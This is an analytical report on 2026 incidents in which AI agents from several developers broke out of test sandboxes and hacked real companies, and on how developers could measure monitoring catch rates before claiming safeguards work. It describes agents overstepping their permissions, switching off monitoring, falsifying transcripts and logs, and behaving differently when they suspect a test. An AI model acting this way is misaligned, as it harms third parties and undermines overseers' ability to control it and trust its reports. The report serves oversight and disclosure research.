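Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The technology news site The Information had reported the hack first (Fortune, 2026). Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, but NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not give more details of what the model had done. It is unclear when the hack happened or who noticed it.

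Irregular said that the cause was the same one that Anthropic had disclosed and that there were "no current open issues", as quoted in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). This may have accurately described its test environments in August, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that there were no more break-ins to disclose. Two more cases from Irregular's tests, Anthropic's fourth incident and one at Google, became public in September.

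Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, which appears in The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google then confirmed it, according to Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026), which adds that Gemini reportedly took no information.

The headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping the matter quiet for months. That is fair only if Google knew about the break-ins during that time, and it is unclear when it found out. If Google learned of them in May, it chose not to publish them, and a duty to disclose would help with that problem. If it learned of them only after the other companies' announcements, its monitoring had failed, which a duty to disclose would not fix.

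### Who noticed, and when

| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | Made public | What the testers had assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim noticed; OpenAI made the link on 20 July after an alert about another attack | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | The sandbox was highly isolated |
| Anthropic, three incidents | April or later | Look-back review, 23–24 July | 30 July | The models had no internet access |
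| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Gathering transcripts for METR, August | 9 September | The model had no internet access |
| AISI | 25–28 July | Security monitoring, 28 July | 4 August | Open internet access was an acceptable risk |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | 5 August, after a press report | The model had no internet access |
| Google | May | Unclear | September, after a press report | The test was cut off from real systems |

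One discovery often led to the next. Hugging Face's findings helped OpenAI confirm what its agents had done, OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search for incidents, and preparing for an outside investigation led Anthropic to find its fourth. AISI made its discovery separately. Its agents began their unauthorised actions four days after OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement had not led AISI to restrict their internet access. It is unclear whether any of these announcements led Meta or Google to search.

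The cases in the table's six rows are not all independent. Irregular ran the tests in all of Anthropic's incidents and in Meta's and Google's, and the same kind of configuration error led to them.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case, it sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site. The police criticised the two months it took to detect and report this. A false tip is easy for the recipient to overlook because people send them too, just as an escaped microbe is easy to overlook where the disease is already common. The developer has the transcript, so it is much better placed to recognise what happened.

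### What the organisations changed

OpenAI now monitors models' written reasoning during training and tests. Previously, its monitoring had concentrated on its own staff's use of coding agents. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Under that rule, the responders who let the test continue on 27 June would have needed a good reason to do so. OpenAI has also restricted internet access from its research systems and is adding automated checks that its controls still work.

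According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents. These checks are useful, but the companies already knew what they were looking for, and catching a known attack in a replay is easier than catching a new one.

Anthropic also set requirements for outside testers to meet before running unreleased models without safeguards, as described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI is building monitoring that can block actions during a test, and will require a specific reason for giving agents internet access. It is also auditing its past tests for similar behaviour, so its count of such cases may rise.

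### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a court to declare this a public nuisance, order OpenAI to change its practices and make it give up any profits from them. In *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, Huo (2026) quotes the claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

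OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards, and said it would continue to work with the attorney general's office.

The technical report contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission six weeks before the break-in, which makes another attempt foreseeable. But the staff had closed the routes they knew about, and the agents found a new one. OpenAI's point about its rivals is true of Anthropic, Meta and Google, but it is a weak defence because a common failing can still be foreseeable.

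The suit may also make other companies more reluctant to disclose problems. According to Boone, Bonta cites OpenAI's report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the attack on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had already announced, but outsiders might never have learned of a problem inside OpenAI's own monitoring. METR's investigators similarly wrote that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern influenced their judgement calls in drafting, though not their conclusions.

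### Did the voluntary system work?

The evidence that voluntary disclosure worked comes mainly from Anthropic. It searched for incidents that no law required it to find, and disclosed break-ins that at least two of the victims had not noticed. It then announced a fourth incident that its first search had missed, and corrected its explanation. OpenAI went public a day after it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, and gave outside researchers more than a thousand transcripts. Legal requirements would probably have produced less disclosure. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, even a bill introduced in Congress that July would require reports only of events outside structured testing. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal disclosure rules for such tests.

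The case is weaker for Meta and Google, whose incidents became public through journalists. It also concerns only what companies did once they knew of an incident, and a zero-incident claim depends on whether they would have known of one. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic could honestly have said that it knew of no break-in by Claude during a test, although at least two had already happened.

Statistics would not have exposed the mistake. If Anthropic had applied the rule of three to the 141,006 runs before searching them, when it had no recorded incidents, the upper limit on the risk would have been 3/141,006, or about one run in 47,000. The search found break-ins in six runs, or about one in 23,500, which is twice that limit. The true rate is uncertain because four of the six were repeats of a single exercise, but the calculation failed because it depended on Anthropic noticing every break-in.

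A low count was also little evidence of how the models would behave if a sandbox failed. As with Dugway's shipments, the chance of harm is the product of two chances, here that a sandbox is open and that the model then attacks something real. Every run in AISI's tests had internet access, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That rate would not apply to every task, because some of AISI's exercises wrongly appeared impossible to solve by permitted means, and some agents reused accounts that others had left behind. But it shows that the clean record could have depended heavily on closed sandboxes rather than on the models' good behaviour.

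The testers had removed safeguards that customers' models have, which is a good reason not to apply the rates from these tests to products. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise systems during its hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. This difference does not make the earlier clean record more credible, because that record concerned the tests themselves, where developers had relied on the sandbox to make up for the missing safeguards.

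Nor do the disclosed totals rank the developers, since Anthropic has four break-ins on record largely because it searched its old transcripts twice.

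## What a developer should show before saying its safeguards have worked

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI gave outside researchers from Apollo Research four claims about its models to test. Apollo studies scheming, in which an AI model covertly works against its developer. One of the claims was "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use," according to the announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

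The sentence only reports an absence, but it becomes a zero-incident claim when someone uses it to argue that OpenAI's safeguards work. Irregular, the testing contractor, made a looser claim of this kind in its August assurance of "no current open issues." OpenAI has at least invited someone to check its claim.

The other three claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The strength of the claim about internal use depends on the last of these, because finding no subversion would mean very little if OpenAI could not detect it.

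### Settling the definition first

OpenAI reported in October that agents had been able to switch off its monitoring. Whether this contradicts the claim depends on what "subversion" means. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the subject as attempts by models to subvert "their own or their successors' alignment or control mechanisms". Monitoring is a control mechanism, so an agent that switched it off would seem to count. If the word covers only secret attempts to pursue the model's own goal, an agent that disabled a monitor because it slowed a task might not count. "Internal use" could also exclude tests, such as the one in which agents attacked OpenAI's research computers in July. Anyone who chose between these meanings after reading the logs could make the claim true or false.

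*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a way to define in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a model, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. An incident is then any event that weakens one of those claims. Suppose one claim is that the model cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training to find and exploit software flaws. If such a person does so on a practice machine with the model's help, that is an incident, although nobody has been harmed and California's law would not require a report.

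The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and chooses what to claim. If a company claims only that its model will not cause a disaster, almost nothing less would count as a failure. Outsiders therefore need to see the claims before the results and be able to object that they are too modest. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' claims, which works only if the claims are specific enough to be proved wrong.

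### Counting the sessions in which it could have happened

A chatbot that answers a question about cooking has no opportunity to break into a server. Only 9.2 million of the about 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's wide search showed signs of internet access. Dividing the number of break-ins by 481 million instead of 9.2 million would make the rate look about 52 times lower.

The developer should therefore publish how much activity could have led to the kind of incident in question, split by model, tools, permissions and safeguards. A million sessions in which an agent could only read files are poor evidence about an agent that can delete them. The count should also cover the period before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which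 happened much earlier in development.

### Planting known cases

A developer can measure the probability that it records a violation with a seeded test. Someone outside the monitoring team places known violations among ordinary sessions, without telling the team which they are, and counts how many the team finds.

Suppose a developer finds no incidents in 10 million agent sessions. If it would have recorded every incident, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 per million sessions. The developer then plants 50 cases, and its monitoring raises an alert for 20 of them. Staff have time to review only half of all alerts, which they pick at random, and they recognise every real incident they review. The recording probability is

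p = (20 / 50) × (1 / 2) = 0.20,

and the upper limit becomes

3 / (10,000,000 × 0.20) = 1.5 per million sessions.

The same clean record is now compatible with an average of 15 incidents in those sessions, where the simple calculation allowed three.

Fifty cases are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely. If monitoring caught only 28 per cent of such cases, it would catch 20 or more out of 50 about one time in twenty, so 28 per cent is the lower 95 per cent confidence limit. Using 28 per cent instead of 40 per cent gives a recording probability of 14 per cent and an upper limit of about 2.1 per million.

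| Assumption | Recording probability | Upper limit per million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The developer records every incident | 100% | 0.3 |
| Monitoring catches 40%, staff review half of alerts | 20% | 1.5 |
| Monitoring catches 28%, staff review half of alerts | 14% | 2.1 |
| As above, but real incidents are half as easy to catch as planted ones | 7% | 4.3 |

Even 2.1 per million is slightly too low. It combines two limits that can each be wrong one time in twenty, so it guarantees only 90 per cent confidence overall. Setting each limit at 97.5 per cent confidence restores 95 per cent overall and raises the result to about 2.8 per million.

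A developer can also use the calculation to decide where to focus its effort. Reviewing every alert would cut the estimate from 1.5 to 0.75. Planting 500 cases and catching 200 would leave the estimate at 1.5 but lower the more cautious figure from 2.1 to about 1.65.

Staff rarely choose alerts at random. If they start with the most suspicious ones, they will probably review more than half of the real incidents. The developer can measure this by following each planted case to the incident log. It should then set *p* to the share of planted cases that reach the log, without halving it again for the unreviewed alerts.

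### Why planted cases may be easier to catch

People plant the violations they can think of, which tend to be the ones their monitors already look for. An Anthropic monitor missed a real attack because Claude had called its surroundings simulated. Planted cases in which the model openly planned a crime would not have exposed that weakness. Planted transcripts are also normally accurate, whereas OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some of their transcripts.

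Outsiders who try to beat the monitors can make the test harder. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Test cases built on those vulnerabilities would give a lower catch rate, perhaps lower than the rate in actual use, because many agents that break a rule do not try to hide it.

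A developer should therefore publish its catch rate for each type of planted case. Suppose ten of the 50 planted cases involve an agent that edits its own log, and monitoring catches none of them. The overall catch rate can still be 40 per cent, but the lower confidence limit on the catch rate for log editing is zero, so the clean record sets no upper limit on how often agents edit their logs.

User complaints provide a check that does not depend on testers imagining what might go wrong. If users report 30 real incidents and monitoring had flagged six of them, it catches about 20 per cent of the incidents that users notice, even if it caught a larger share of the seeded ones.

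### Whether the safeguard had anything to stop

Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries monitor for near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Near misses are also a developer's best measure of how often a safeguard has been needed.

Suppose agents try 2,000 times to reach a forbidden website and a sandbox blocks every attempt. By the rule of three, we can be 95 per cent confident that the sandbox lets through at most 0.15 per cent of such attempts. If no agent had tried, there would also be no escapes, but that would not be evidence that the sandbox works. The sandbox can easily log the attempts it blocks. But an agent that finds an unknown way out, as OpenAI's agents did in July, may leave no trace in those logs, so the developer also has to monitor the network outside the sandbox.

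A more direct test is to remove the safeguard where doing so can't cause harm, much as the polyoma researchers cut the viral DNA free to check that it could infect mice. A developer could give a model the same tasks with and without a safeguard, inside an outer barrier that the developer has checked. If the model takes unauthorised actions in 20 of 100 runs without the safeguard and in none of 100 with it, the developer can attribute the difference to the safeguard. If the model takes none in either set, it may be well behaved, but the developer still doesn't know how well the safeguard would restrain a worse-behaved model.

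AISI's tests with open internet access were an accidental version of this, with real targets. Their results suggest that earlier clean records may be largely due to closed sandboxes.

### What staff know and old logs contain

Staff can notice things that monitors miss, such as a colleague's decision to ignore an alert. An OpenAI engineer who disagreed with the decision to let a hacking test continue on 27 June would have needed a way to tell someone else without risking their job. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear legal protection for whistleblowers and "safe harbors" that shield outside evaluators. A developer that cites a clean record should describe its confidential channel and publish how many concerns staff raised through it. If 3,000 employees raised none in a year, they most likely did not know about the channel or did not trust it.

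Developers should also repeat look-back reviews as their monitors improve, since a first search can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did. Transcripts alone may not be enough, because an agent's log may not show that a supposedly isolated machine was online. Sidhu and colleagues argue that companies need to preserve technical context, such as changes to an agent's permissions, and organisational context, such as who approved a change and what risks they assumed. With both, an investigator could tell which past tests had relied on a mistaken belief about internet access.

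### Outsiders who can publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, since some of it could help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto over METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

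METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full version, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

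Anthropic said the missing material could help its rivals advance faster. That is a fair reason to withhold research methods, but it would seldom justify withholding a count of incidents or a monitor's catch rate. If a developer redacted those, readers could not calculate an upper limit.

Outside reviewers have already changed what readers can conclude from risk reports, in which developers assess the dangers of their own models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on risks from automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August edition, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's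 report would not have known about this disagreement.

According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company chose four organisations for the first phase of its own programme. The table shows how the terms differ for three of the arrangements at the two companies.

| Arrangement | Access | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
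| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, studying training, tests and internal use within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

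METR will also examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, and look for failures that OpenAI's monitors may have missed. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors. Of all these plans, that test comes closest to measuring the probability that a failure is recorded. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

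Apollo's work bears most directly on the claim about internal use, but one of its terms could keep relevant evidence from the public. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI against rumours, but if an engineer describes an episode that nobody wrote down, OpenAI can keep the details private by declining to confirm them. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

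Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz welcomes the four arrangements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give evaluators.

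Giving evaluators access to models does not guarantee that they will find incidents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Claude had already broken into a real system in January, during a contractor's hacking test, but nobody discovered this until August. The test may have been outside METR's scope, because METR was assessing risks from agents the companies used internally. To vouch for a clean record, evaluators need logs of the activity it covers and enough time to search them.

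Once a developer has released a model, outsiders can also test it without the developer's cooperation. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Public tests let anyone compare models under the same conditions, but they cannot show how many incidents a developer missed in its own logs.

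### How well the comparison with laboratories holds

AI developers can collect much better evidence than laboratories. An agent's session can leave a full transcript that can be searched later with better tools, whereas a needlestick leaves no recording. A developer can also restart an agent from the moment before an incident and repeat the situation 1,000 times, which a biosafety officer cannot do with a technician's slip. If the agent misbehaves in 30 of the repeats, the developer has learned from one event that the behaviour occurs about 3 per cent of the time in that situation. Privacy limits this advantage, since logging customers' data raises objections that logging a company's own tests does not.

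Models may also recognise tests, which Apollo Research lists among the reasons why testing a finished model is not enough. People also change their behaviour when they expect to be checked, and laboratories have cut back their select agent work before announced inspections, but a microbe infects people at the same rate whether or not anyone is watching. If a model behaves well in 100 runs because it recognises them as tests, the runs are no evidence about real use. A model may also mistake real use for a test, as when Claude wrote that its surroundings were simulated while it attacked real systems. Starting tests from copies of real sessions would make them harder to recognise, though a model might still notice small differences.

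Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent with the right permissions can alter the log of what it did. A developer should therefore store logs where its agents cannot write to them, and compare those logs with independent records, such as network traffic.

The most important difference for the calculation is that copies of a model tend to fail together because they all have the same flaws, whereas one technician's slip has little effect on whether another slips the same day. Suppose the 10 million sessions came from 20 combinations of model, tools and settings, and that some flaw would make a whole combination unsafe. The developer has then tested for such a flaw only 20 times. If none of the combinations had one, the upper limit on the chance that the next one will is 14 per cent, since 0.86^20 is about 0.05. The incident rate under the present settings could therefore be below three per million sessions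 while the next release has a one in seven chance of being unsafe.

Laboratories that handle select agents also face inspectors they did not choose. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, examined the US select agent programme as a model for AI regulation. By 2016, when some 300 organisations were registered, the programme had suspended or revoked the registrations of about ten. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take this as a sign that it prevented risky behaviour. The figure shows that inspectors act on what they find, but Texas A&M and Dugway both passed inspections while they had serious unreported problems. A developer facing inspectors with legal powers would no longer control who inspects it or for how long, but the inspectors would still depend on the quality of its logs.

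Anderson-Samways and Acharya also warn that checklists suit known hazards but do badly with uncertain ones. They suggest combining checklists with an assessment of the risks in each case, as Canada does for pathogens. The evidence described here has the same weakness as a checklist. A developer could define break-ins carefully, count its sessions and plant hundreds of cases, and still have no evidence about a kind of harm that nobody had thought to define.

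### Is the standard too costly?

Reading alerts would probably be the largest regular expense. If monitoring flags one in 10,000 of the 10 million sessions, staff have 1,000 alerts to read, which would take one person about a month at ten minutes each. If it flags one in 100, they have 100,000, which would take ten people about a year. Sidhu and colleagues warn that this burden may grow as monitoring becomes more sensitive.

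A developer that cannot read every alert can read a random sample and accept a weaker conclusion. If staff in the example reviewed a tenth of the alerts, the recording probability would be 4 per cent and the upper limit would be 7.5 per million. Whether that limit is low enough depends on how much harm an incident could do.

Small companies with harmless products need not do any of this. Ortega's proposal puts little burden on developers whose systems pose no serious threat, and a similar rule would make sense here. A company that has not measured its catch rate can also avoid the expense by saying only "We know of no incidents," which is honest as long as the company does not go on to say that its safeguards have worked.

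Developers that regard session numbers as commercial secrets could publish a minimum instead. A company that has run 14 million sessions can say it has run at least 10 million. The resulting upper limit on the incident rate is still valid, though a little higher than the exact number would give.

Customers and journalists may think a developer that reports its monitors caught only 20 of 50 planted cases is less safe than a rival that reports nothing. They may not realise that the rival's clean record puts no upper limit on how many incidents it has had. A regulator could remove the disadvantage of being candid by requiring every large developer that cites a clean record to publish its catch rate with it.
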